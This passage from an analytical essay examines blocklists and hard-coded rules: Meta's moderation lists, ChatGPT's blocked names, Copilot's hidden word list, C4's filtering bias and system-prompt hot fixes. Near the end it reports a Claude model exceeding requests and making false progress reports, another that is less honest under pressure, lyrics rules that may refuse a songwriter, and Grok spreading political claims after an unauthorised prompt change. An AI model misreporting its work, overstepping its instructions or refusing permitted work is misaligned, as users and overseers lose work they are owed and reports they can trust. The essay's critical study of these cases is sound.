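BSR called the incident a key example of a lack of oversight. It recommended that Meta's own staff approve any keyword outsourced workers want to add to a blocklist, and that Meta check the quality of all new entries to its hashtag and keyword lists. A second person would then check entries taken from the source list before they went live, much as Bluesky's analysts once had to go through an engineer.

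It is less clear what Meta changed. In its final update on BSR's advice, Meta (2025) reported that it had fully implemented 16 of the 21 recommendations, was still working on one and would take no further action on four. Meta discusses only the five recommendations that were unfinished in mid-2024, and the two about blocklists are not among them. Those two may well be among the 16, but Meta doesn't explain who can now add a term or who has to approve it. Meta did report that since November 2024 it has sent Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect.

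Separately, Meta audited its slur lists for 22 countries that held elections in 2024, according to the Oversight Board. Such an audit can find outdated entries, while BSR's recommendations would stop bad ones from being added.

BSR found unintentional bias but no evidence that Meta or its staff had intended to discriminate. The bias arose partly because the lists drew on governments' terrorist designations, which focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim. A company that copies these designations will make more decisions about Muslims' posts, including more mistaken ones. US law on support for terrorist organisations, which Meta has to follow, did not require it to hide the name of a mosque.

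BSR also found that Meta had missed harmful posts in both Arabic and Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, which probably helps explain why it missed more in Hebrew and wrongly removed more in Arabic. BSR cautioned that nobody knew how many posts in each language broke the rules, so it could not say what the correct rates would have been.

### One wrong entry and every copy of a cartoon

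In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with a caption that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Meta removed the post in January 2022. By then it had only three views, and nobody had reported it.

The cartoon had matched an entry in one of Meta's Media Matching Service banks, which hold images that reviewers have decided break the rules. The software converts each banked image into a string of data called a hash and compares other images with it. It can check new uploads or search old posts, so it could find a cartoon from 2020. A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations.

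To guard against such mistakes, Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image was added to any bank under its policy on dangerous organisations. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) does not explain why this safeguard failed. Two people who work from the same instructions and lack the same local knowledge can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

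Once the cartoon was in the bank, Meta removed copies of it across the platform. Meta told the Board how many it had removed but did not allow it to publish the number. Users appealed against 215 of the removals, and reviewers upheld 210 of the appeals (98%). The Colombian user was one of the five who lost. Meta's reviewer correctly reversed the finding that the cartoon broke the policy on dangerous organisations, but then wrongly decided that it incited violence.

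That failed appeal brought the case to the Board. The 210 people who won their appeals had their posts back and no reason to take the matter further. Meta did not remove the cartoon from the bank, restore the remaining copies or cancel the penalties until the Board chose the case.

### Why 210 successful appeals didn't correct the list

On appeal, a reviewer decided whether one post broke the rules. If it didn't, Meta restored the post, but the entry stayed in the bank and could trigger the removal of the next copy. Similarly, approving a post in Reddit's moderation queue doesn't change the rule that held it.

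Meta had a system that was supposed to raise an alert when users won many appeals over the same stored image, and it did so around the time of the Colombian removal. The alert went to an engineering team, but the Oversight Board could not establish whether the engineers told the people responsible for reassessing the image. A month later nobody had reassessed it, and Meta could not say when it would have acted.

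A handful of successful appeals should have been enough for Meta to suspend the entry while someone reviewed it, long before the total reached 210. Posts containing the same word can mean different things, but these appeals all concerned copies of the same picture. If the cartoon had really broken the rules, and reviewers wrongly restored such images one time in ten, with each decision independent of the others, five appeals in a row would succeed only once in 100,000 cases.

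Meta later described a tool that does this. Its "appeals circuit breaker" pauses the matching of an image after a small number of successful appeals, provided that the ratio of successful to unsuccessful ones is high enough, and sends the image back for review. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, also describes these measures:

- Staff can move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which prevents future removals.
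- For some established banks, teams identify images with many appeals within 48 hours so that reviewers can consider them again.
- A "hygiene sweep", then in early testing, looks for patterns in appeals that could reveal why a bank makes mistakes.

The circuit breaker fixes the fault in the Colombian case because it pauses an entry before anyone reads an alert. But Meta was introducing these tools one bank at a time, and did not disclose how many appeals would trigger a pause. The ignore bank is also an allow list, so its entries can go out of date, as Microsoft customers' entries did.

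Meta refused to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that separate figures would be confusing because a later step in the larger system may correct a bank's mistake. That is a fair point about the system's overall accuracy but a poor reason to withhold the figures, because in Colombia the later step corrected 210 posts and left the cause in place. The overall figures that Meta does publish can't fill this gap. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since it began trying to reduce them, which is little help to users in Colombia or Gaza in judging how often mistakes happen there.

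Appeals also miss some bad rules. They work well when a reviewer can see that an entry contradicts the policy, as with the cartoon. With "shaheed", the policy itself was at fault, so a reviewer who followed it would have rejected the appeal about the road, and a low rate of successful appeals would have made the rule look accurate. The blocked hashtag produced no successful appeals either, because Meta had hidden it from search without removing anyone's post.

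Many people never appeal. BSR found that during the 2021 conflict, users received strikes for posts that Meta had removed by mistake, and those who didn't appeal kept the strikes. A company that relies on appeals should therefore also check a random sample of each rule's removals, whether or not anyone appealed them.

### Emergency thresholds after October 2023

Meta also changes how readily its systems act in a crisis. In May 2021 it reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared posts in Israel and Palestine, whatever they contained. BSR calls this a "break-the-glass" measure. After the attack of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the scores at which its classifiers automatically removed posts for hate speech, incitement or bullying. Lowering the scores removes more harmful posts but also more harmless ones, such as reports and pictures of the violence.

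Meta introduced the lower thresholds as a temporary measure but had not restored the old ones by 11 December, more than two months later. The Oversight Board disclosed this in its December decision about a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's software had removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal, both without human review. Appeals decided by a classifier can't show that the classifier is wrong, so the lower thresholds could cause more mistakes without a matching rise in successful appeals.

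With an end date, somebody at Meta would have had to decide whether the emergency still justified the extra mistakes. In its advice on "shaheed" the following March, the Board asked the company to explain publicly how it sets the thresholds for removing a post, sending it to a reviewer or leaving it alone. Meta updated several public pages and marked the request as complete. Its summary of the updates mentions thresholds for penalising accounts, but not the scores at which its classifiers remove posts.

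## Blocked words and names in ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and training data

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users found that whenever a conversation included the name "David Mayer", the app displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for the names of two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Users soon had a list of six names, which also included Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

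### A filter outside the model

The model itself could produce these names. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that they caused no errors in the programming interface that other companies use to access OpenAI's models, or on OpenAI's test site for developers. The cause was therefore something OpenAI had added to the ChatGPT app, which Ars Technica identified as a hard-coded filter that checks the model's output before the user receives it.

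In one of 404 Media's examples, a prompt that contained the name only in reverse, with a request to read it from right to left, still ended the chat. A filter that looked for the name in the prompt would have found nothing, so something must have checked the reply.

The filter was an override, and like Meta's ban on "shaheed" it ignored the rest of the text. It also applied only to the ChatGPT app. In 2023 ChatGPT had falsely reported that Turley had been accused of sexual harassment, and the Washington Post found that Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, repeated the story. Blocking Turley's name in the app didn't remove the falsehood from the model, so other products built on the same model could still produce it.

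### Why these six names

The block on Hood's name has the clearest history. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery. He was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. According to Ars Technica, the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* recalls that about a month after Hood's threat, a reader pointed out that ChatGPT broke when it reached his name, which meant the filter blocked true statements about him as well.

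A narrower word rule would have been hard to write, because a filter that stopped only replies containing both "Brian Hood" and "bribery" would still have stopped accurate accounts of how he exposed bribery. To block only false accounts, OpenAI would have needed a system that checks what a sentence claims about Hood, which takes longer to build than a list of names.

The reasons for blocking the other names are less certain. Turley wrote publicly in April 2023 about the invented harassment claim, for which ChatGPT had cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained online how to use European privacy law to make OpenAI delete the data ChatGPT had on him. Zittrain had neither threatened to sue nor asked for a block, according to Techdirt, and nobody seemed to know why Faber, a television presenter, was on the list.

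Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, suggested that the link between them was that ChatGPT had told false stories about them all. There is good evidence of such stories for Hood and Turley, but not for Zittrain or Faber. Not every complaint led to a block. Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, but when Ars Technica tried his name, ChatGPT continued as normal.

Techdirt accused Ars Technica of presenting speculation as knowledge. Benj Edwards, the Ars Technica reporter, replied in the comments that the filter dated from the settlement with Hood and that OpenAI had not disputed his reporting. His account of the filter's origin is convincing, but he had only inferred the reason for most of the other names.

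An OpenAI spokesperson told the Guardian that David Mayer's name was blocked because "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and that it should have appeared in responses. If so, an automatic tool could put a name on the list, or at least cause a block, without a complaint from anyone. The statement left out what the tool was meant to detect and which David Mayer had triggered it.

One candidate was a theatre historian in Manchester who had died in 2023. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* reproduces the opening of a New York Times report on the trouble he had because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used his name. Nobody has shown that this confusion caused ChatGPT's error. Other users suspected David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but Ars Technica found no evidence for that either.

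### Namesakes and the lack of an appeal

Hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and the filter couldn't distinguish between them. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who has a pupil with that name and asks ChatGPT to sort a class list. The request would have failed even though it had nothing to do with the person behind the block. Meta's block on #AlAqsa also couldn't distinguish between different uses of the same name.

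The filter, which was meant to protect a few people from false statements, also let outsiders interfere with other people's use of ChatGPT. If someone placed a blocked name in material that a user asked ChatGPT to read, the chat could stop without the user understanding why.

Turley wrote that OpenAI never contacted him, although his name had caused the error for more than a year. Users didn't get an explanation either, because the message looked like a technical fault. Two readers of his column asked ChatGPT why it happened and got general remarks about privacy, defamation and unreliable information. These were guesses, since the filter ran outside the model and the model had no access to the filter's list.

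Publicity seems to have got a name unblocked faster than any complaint. Users first asked about David Mayer on Reddit on 26 November, and the name worked again by 2 December. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that OpenAI had quietly fixed it while other names still caused the error. Turley wrote in mid-December that his own name was still blocked. It is unclear whether any of the five remaining blocks are still in place in 2026.

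Critics proposed different remedies. Turley thought only legislation would help, and asked whether people should have a "positive right to be known", which has no established precedent in US law. Techdirt argued that anyone who publishes a chatbot's false statement without checking it should bear the liability, so that AI companies would have less reason to block names. It called blocking names cheap but hardly sustainable.

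A quick block was defensible in April 2023, when leaving the name unblocked risked another false accusation of a crime. It became harder to defend with each month that OpenAI left it in place without telling the person concerned. If a newer model no longer invents the story about Turley, the block is no longer needed and stops only harmless answers about his work. OpenAI could check this by asking the model about each blocked person through the programming interface, where the filter doesn't apply, and having someone fact-check the answers.

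### Copilot's hidden word list

GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it came with a hidden blocklist of 1,170 words. NYU's *Banned* describes the list as a way to stop Copilot from responding to offensive terms or producing them. But the list also contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist".

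GitHub had stored the words as hashes, which are codes calculated from each word. Nobody can read a word from its hash, so anyone who wants to know what is on such a list has to guess words, hash them and look for matches. This keeps offensive words out of plain view in the software, but it also prevents a customer, or a new employee at GitHub, from reading the list and questioning an entry.

Dolan-Gavitt called the method unsophisticated, "really just a list of bad words". He thought some entries were there to avoid embarrassment rather than to protect users from offensive text. A company that fears a viral post about its product has a reason to block any word that might appear in one, even an inoffensive word like "Palestine", because a suggestion containing it could be offensive.

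Developers later complained that ordinary identity terms stopped Copilot from working. In *Copilot stops working on gender*, a thread on GitHub's discussion site, one user reported that autocompletion stopped on code containing "gender" or "sex" and called this "unexpected and undocumented". Another user worked in fashion, where age and gender are basic data categories. A third suggested disguising the words in the code, which would make it harder for colleagues to read.

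A programmer carried out a small test in *GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?*. The test used a table of figures for Canadian cities and asked Copilot to help write one short function for each column, such as population or median income. All the functions did the same job and differed only in the name of the column:

| Column | Result |
|---|---|
| Population, median age, median income | Copilot wrote the function |
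| Immigrants | Copilot stopped at three places |
| University graduates | Copilot wrote the function |
| Transgender people | Copilot stopped at three places |
| Data scientists | Copilot wrote the function |

At each of the three places, the next word should have been the name of the group. The author considered another explanation, that Copilot had seen less code about immigration and gender identity than about income or education. The author used the column for data scientists to check this. Canada's census asks about immigration but not about data science, so data scientists should have been at least as unfamiliar to Copilot as immigrants.

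Outsiders can use this test to look for unequal treatment without seeing the list. They keep the task the same, change one word and compare the results. But the author tried each word only once or a few times, and a trained classifier for sensitive topics could produce the same pattern as a word list. Neither this test nor the discussion thread proves that the words on the 2021 list caused the later stoppages.

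GitHub has described its filters in general terms. Salva, in *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, says the company checks both the programmer's prompt and the model's response for hate speech, sexual content, violence and signs of self-harm. GitHub cuts short or discards a response that fails, which would explain why a programmer sees no suggestion. ChatGPT's users received an error, but a Copilot user can't easily tell whether a suggestion was blocked or the model had none to offer.

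GitHub's *Application card*, online in July 2026, still describes content filters for harmful or offensive material. According to the card, GitHub evaluates new models partly by measuring how often Copilot shows a suggestion and how often programmers accept it. A filter triggered by the word "gender" would hardly change either figure, because most lines of code don't contain it. Programmers who work on hospital records or census data could lose much of Copilot's help without any visible drop in the average. GitHub could find the problem by running harmless pairs of tasks, like those in the Canadian test, each time it changes a model or a filter.

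### A word list made for a picture library

Companies sometimes reuse blocklists that others wrote. Shutterstock, which sells stock images, published one of the most widely reused, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, in 28 languages and dialects, including Klingon. Shutterstock used the list to filter its search suggestions and image recommendations.

Its staff chose words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They warned that the answer was subjective and varied between cultures, and that they could only make their best guess. They also invited people to add words.

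The list suited its original purpose. If a search box doesn't complete the word "sex", a user who wants pictures for an article on sex education only has to type a few more letters. The company could therefore reasonably add any word to the list that might cause embarrassment.

Researchers at Google later used the list to build the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a collection of English web pages for training language models. They started with web pages that the nonprofit Common Crawl had collected in April 2019 and applied a series of filters, such as one that discarded pages with fewer than five sentences. Another discarded every page that contained any word on the list, so one listed word was enough to remove an entire long medical article.

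The C4 filter removed pages from training data rather than blocking messages in a live product. A model trained on C4 may still use the listed words, but it learns from a collection in which some kinds of writing are rarer. Users can't see which pages are missing, and nobody notifies the people who wrote them. The effect is also hard to reverse. OpenAI could unblock the name "David Mayer" within days, but deleting a word from the C4 list doesn't change a model that has already been trained.

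### What the list removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined what C4's builders had thrown away. Google's researchers had published the scripts for creating C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars, so few people could check the result. Dodge and colleagues recreated the collection with all its filters and again with every filter except the word list. The difference between the two versions consists of the pages that only the list removed, which correspond to rule-only hits:

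| Version | Pages | Tokens (words and punctuation marks) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| With the word list | 365 million | 156 billion |
| Removed by the list alone | 30 million | 42 billion |

The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged around 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for the pages that remained, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. The rule therefore tended to discard long documents, even when the listed word had little to do with their subject.

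Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages by computer into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Some of these pages may have been offensive in another way, but anyone who read a hundred of the removed pages would have seen that the list removed far more than pornography.

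They then tested whether the list removed pages about some groups more often than others. They searched for 22 sets of terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and calculated a measure called pointwise mutual information for each:

PMI = log [P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal))]

Here P is the share of pages that meet a given condition. The measure is zero if the list removes the same share of pages that mention a group as of all pages. If the list removes 8% of all pages but 16% of those that mention a group, the fraction in brackets is 2 and the measure is positive. The list was more likely to remove pages with terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", than pages with terms for race or ethnicity.

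Many pages that mention these terms are pornographic, so a high removal rate doesn't prove that the filter made mistakes. Dodge and colleagues therefore read a sample of 50 documents. They found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or relationships. The percentages are rough because the sample was small, but they show that the list discarded a substantial amount of harmless writing about gay people.

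### Removal rates by dialect

The largest differences were between dialects of English. Dodge and colleagues couldn't know who had written each page, and thought it would be wrong to guess. They used an existing statistical model that estimates a text's dialect from its words. Its developers had trained it on 60 million tweets with known locations, together with US census data on race and ethnicity. It assigned each page to the most probable of four categories:

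| Dialect | Share of pages the list removed | Share of the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

A page in African American English was almost seven times as likely to be removed as one in White-aligned English. This difference is not visible in the overall removal rate of 8%, because so few of the original pages were in African American English.

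African American English was already rare in the pages that passed C4's other filters, so the word list didn't cause most of its scarcity. If 0.07% of the finished collection is in the dialect after a loss of 42%, the share before the list was about 0.11%. Removing the list would have recovered many of these pages, but C4 would still have contained very little of the dialect.

The dialect model is also limited because it learned from tweets, which differ from most web pages. Some words probably both mark a page as African American English and get it removed. For example, the list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and Dodge and colleagues note that people find it less offensive when a Black speaker uses it. If the model associates this word with African American English, it would have this double effect. The 42% is still a fair measure of how much text with these features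 the list discarded, but it doesn't measure how many Black authors lost a page.

The removal rates also don't show how often the list removed harmless pages. To compare those errors, researchers would have to read a sample of pages in each dialect, identify the harmless ones and count how many the list removed. Dodge and colleagues read samples of pages that mention sexual orientation but reported no such check for dialect. Still, the gap between 42% and 6.2% is large enough that dataset builders should look for the cause before they use the filter.

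Dodge and colleagues advised against any use of blocklists to filter web text. They argued that a model trained on the filtered text will work less well on writing by and about minorities, although they didn't train models with and without the list to measure the effect. They also pointed out that blocklists miss hateful text that contains none of the listed words.

C4's builders needed some way to remove pornography from billions of pages, and a word list takes little computation and is easy to explain. They could have done less damage with the same list by discarding a page only if it contained several listed words, or a certain proportion of them. The Shutterstock list had no such threshold because it was written for search suggestions, which are only a few words long and don't need one.

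### Borrowed lists in later datasets

Some later datasets filter by web address, which avoids discarding a medical article on an ordinary site because of one word. The 2022 version of OSCAR, a multilingual collection of web text, uses the UT1 blocklist to filter adult content, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). UT1's adult section has about 3.7 million entries. Fabrice Prigent maintains the list and updates it two or three times a week.

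But UT1 is also a borrowed list, one that schools commonly use to control internet access. Its adult section includes some social networks where users may post sexual material. A school may have good reason to block an entire network during lessons, but a dataset builder who applies the same entry also loses all the harmless conversations there, much as C4's builders lost whole pages.

*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a mixture of the two methods. Its authors found that UT1 covered too few Japanese sites, so they also blocked any site on which more than a small share of pages named a dating site or contained forbidden expressions. They set these limits by hand and chose to catch as much harmful material as possible, even if that made the filter less precise. As a result, their blocklist includes many harmless websites, but they chose the limits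 for their own purpose and told later users about this flaw.

The Shutterstock list has a successor, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*. Its volunteers say Shutterstock no longer maintains the original, so they merged it with other lists from around the web, many of them also abandoned. The result has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages and still needs review by native speakers. The compilers of each source list had their own reasons for including a word, and a merged list doesn't preserve those reasons. Someone who downloads it to save work is unlikely to read every entry, and few people could judge words in 75 languages.

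IFTAS, which supports volunteer moderators on social networks, still includes the Shutterstock list among its resources, with a warning about the unintended effects of word filters. It suggests that moderators could use such lists to flag material for human review as well as to restrict it. If the list only flagged material, a moderator would spend a few seconds checking a page that contained a word Shutterstock's staff chose for a search box, and the filter would not remove the whole page automatically.

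## Corrections written into system prompts at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

Laboratories can't easily remove an unwanted behavior that a language model learned in training. They can train the next model differently, but people are already using the current one, so laboratories often add a sentence to its system prompt to correct the behavior. The technology writer Drew Breunig calls such a sentence a "hot fix", a programmers' term for a quick repair to software in use.

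Breunig (2025) compared Anthropic's prompts for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. The older prompt contained several hot fixes, including an instruction to count letters step by step, because language models often miscounted the R's in "strawberry". Anthropic had removed all of these from the Claude 4 prompt, yet Claude 4 got the strawberry question right, so Breunig concluded that the company had trained the fault away. The new prompt added a hot fix telling Claude not to begin a reply by praising the question. About a month earlier, OpenAI had released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. Breunig thought this left Anthropic too little time to train its own model against the habit.

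News can also come too late for training. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) that the Opus 4.6 prompt stated that Donald Trump was president, because the model might otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the sentence for Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026. The later Opus 5 prompt includes a notice that Anthropic had suspended access to two of its models in June 2026 and restored it on 1 July (quoted in Willison, 2026).

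A newer model makes most such notices unnecessary, but some need checking for as long as they stay in use. The June 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5 appears in English on Anthropic's Russian documentation page *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026). The prompt instructs the model to direct people with eating disorders to one charity's helpline because another's has closed. If that helpline closes too, the model will send people in distress to a number that no longer works until someone at Anthropic notices.

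### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models came to use goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that the words were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

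The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language, but this was only part of the cause. OpenAI had also trained its models for the personality by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens those that score well. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the score for the Nerdy personality favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same task. OpenAI applied this score only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the words became more common by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Some of the model's answers then became training examples, which reinforced the pattern.

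OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty score and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company added a ban on mentioning such creatures to the Codex prompt.

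OpenAI's Codex system prompt twice bans GPT-5.5 from mentioning "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless the user's request clearly calls for them, according to *OpenAI's Codex system prompt bans GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins*, Random Chaos' summary of an Ars Technica report. The prompts for earlier models in the same file don't contain the ban.

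This rule is broader than the problem it corrects. OpenAI had found that most of the model's uses of "frog" were legitimate, but the phrase "other animals" also covers frogs. The exception for relevant requests should prevent most false positives, and a programmer loses very little if the model leaves out a frog metaphor.

OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without any prompt line containing "goblins". Anyone can therefore run the same tasks with and without the ban to see whether it still makes a difference. Users of GitHub Copilot had no such way to test its hidden word list. It is unclear whether the prompts for models after GPT-5.5 still include the ban. A model trained on the filtered data may not need it, but the ban does so little harm that nobody has much reason to delete it.

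### Fixes that come and go in Claude's prompts

A hot fix should disappear once a new model no longer needs it, but one of Anthropic's came back. It asks Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward":

| Model | Date of prompt | Contains the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | No |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | No |
| Fable 5.1 | By 2 September 2026 | Yes |

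In April Willison presumed that Anthropic had removed the line because the new model no longer overused the words. When the line returned, Breunig suggested in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) that the habit had been hard to train out of Fable 5.1, or that somebody had reported it too late. Opus and Fable are separate model series, so a fix in one may not have carried over to the other. A team that deletes a hot fix should keep the examples that first showed the fault and test each new model on them.

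The new version of the ban explains that such words make Claude sound less sincere. Anthropic also added a reason when it relaxed its rule against bullet points. The Fable 5 prompt discouraged them without explaining why, and Breunig thinks this helped produce prose that reads like a list squeezed into paragraphs. The Fable 5.1 prompt allows bullet points where they make an answer clearer, but not in personal conversations, where they would seem too formal. A reason can help the model with cases the rule doesn't mention, and it lets a later editor judge whether the rule is still needed.

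Lawsuits can also prompt new rules. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes a long section that Anthropic added for Fable 5.1 within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company. Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. The section forbids Claude to reproduce song lyrics, even lines that users paste in one at a time and describe as their own. This closes an obvious loophole, but Claude could also refuse a songwriter working on a new song.

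The section makes an exception for songs and poems first published before 1929. In the United States, works published before 1931 were free of copyright in 2026, and that cutoff moves forward a year every January. Anthropic may have chosen 1929 to be cautious. But the year is fixed in the text, like the one in SpamAssassin's date rule, so the rule will wrongly cover more works each year unless somebody edits it. Here the error grows slowly, so nobody is likely to notice it on a particular day.

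Some changes concern users' safety. Anthropic added a line to the Fable 5.1 prompt against telling people that self-harm works or helps them, even if they say it does. Breunig assumes that Anthropic also trains for this, but that the training can conflict with a model's tendency to agree with users. Anthropic also removed an instruction for Claude not to encourage reliance on itself or ask people to keep talking. Breunig wanted to see the data behind this deletion. The instruction may have made Claude end conversations abruptly, reduced use of the product, or become unnecessary because of training. These explanations have very different implications for users, and the prompts alone can't show which is right.

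### Why old instructions can harm a newer model

In July 2026 Anthropic announced a much larger deletion, of over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for its newest models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), written by staff member Thariq Shihipar, gives an example. The old prompt instructed Claude to write no comments (notes that explain code to human readers) by default, and never more than one short line. Anthropic knew that complicated code sometimes needs longer comments, but it accepted the limit because older models often wrote incorrect ones. The new prompt instructs Claude to write code that "reads like the surrounding code", with a similar amount of commenting.

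The old rule made sense for a model that wrote bad comments, but it only stops a better model from writing useful ones. This resembles the "improvement deadlock" that Sculley and colleagues describe.

A newer model may also follow an instruction more literally than an older one. In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic suggested one search for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, it replaced these numbers with advice to search as often as a good answer requires. Breunig suggests that the model had been following the numbers too closely. A model that took "three to five" literally would run an unnecessary third search for a medium task that needed only two.

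Examples can restrict a model in a similar way. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Shihipar said the newest models are more imaginative than the examples people give them. In one example in the Fable 5.1 prompt, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. The sample answer declines to draw Sonic, a video game character, and offers a skateboarding axolotl, a kind of salamander, instead. When Willison sent the same request, Claude also offered a skateboarding axolotl. Willison ran only one test and used the example's exact wording, so the result doesn't show how far the example influences other drawings.

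Instructions from different places can also conflict. Anthropic's staff read records of their own work with Claude Code and found requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The instructions came from the system prompt, users' requests and users' own instruction files, which also tend to grow. Claude could usually work out what the person wanted, but it first had to put effort into reconciling the instructions.

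An unchanged instruction can trigger a new filter. People often asked earlier models to explain their reasoning in the answer. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that this request can now cause a refusal, because Anthropic added a filter against attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. The system may then pass the request to the older Opus 4.8. A company that moved to Fable 5 without editing its prompt could therefore pay for the better model but often get answers from Opus 4.8.

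Anthropic's guide advises people to review instructions written for earlier models and consider removing them if the model does better without them. Breunig reports that the writer Mike Taylor got poor results when he used old instructions for making slides with Fable, and much better results after he deleted a good part of them.

But the guide also recommends new instructions. Fable 5 sometimes does things nobody asked for, such as drafting an e-mail, so Anthropic advises users to set limits. It suggests asking the model to check every progress report against what it has done. In Anthropic's tests, this nearly eliminated false reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. So a shorter prompt is not always better, and a team has to test its instructions on the new model to find out which still help.

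### What a coding evaluation can't show about safety rules

Anthropic reported that the shorter Claude Code prompt caused "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". This is good evidence that the deleted text was no longer helping Claude write working code. But Anthropic had written some of its strongest instructions to prevent rare disasters, such as deleting a user's files, and it has since removed many of these instructions too. Coding evaluations typically check whether a model's finished code works, so they reveal little about such accidents.

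Suppose the shorter prompt caused Claude to delete the wrong files in one task out of 10,000. An evaluation with 500 tasks would have a 95% chance of including no such deletion. If users gave Claude a million tasks a day, about 100 would end with lost files. Even if a deletion occurred during the evaluation, the score would stay the same as long as the code still passed its tests.

Rates this low are realistic. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic puts one group of unwanted actions at fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. Anthropic also found that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to state falsehoods when instructed to in a system prompt. A company that chose its model or prompt by coding scores alone would not have discovered either problem.

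To test the effect of deleting a safety rule, developers need situations in which the rule would matter. They could give the model a full disk and a folder that looks disposable but contains somebody's only copy of their work. They would then run the task thousands of times with the old and new prompts and count how often the model deletes the folder. Anthropic may have run such tests, but its announcement gives only the coding result. Its guide to Fable 5 still suggests telling the model to check the evidence before running any command that deletes files, restarts a system or changes its settings.

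### Grok's prompt in May and July 2025

Harmful instructions in the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok reached the public twice within two months. Grok replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, somebody changed its prompt so that it gave a particular answer on a political topic, and it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI called the change unauthorised, and whoever made it had got around the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

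It was the second such case that year. In February Grok had briefly censored some sources, and xAI blamed that on an unauthorised change too. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote in a since-deleted post that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

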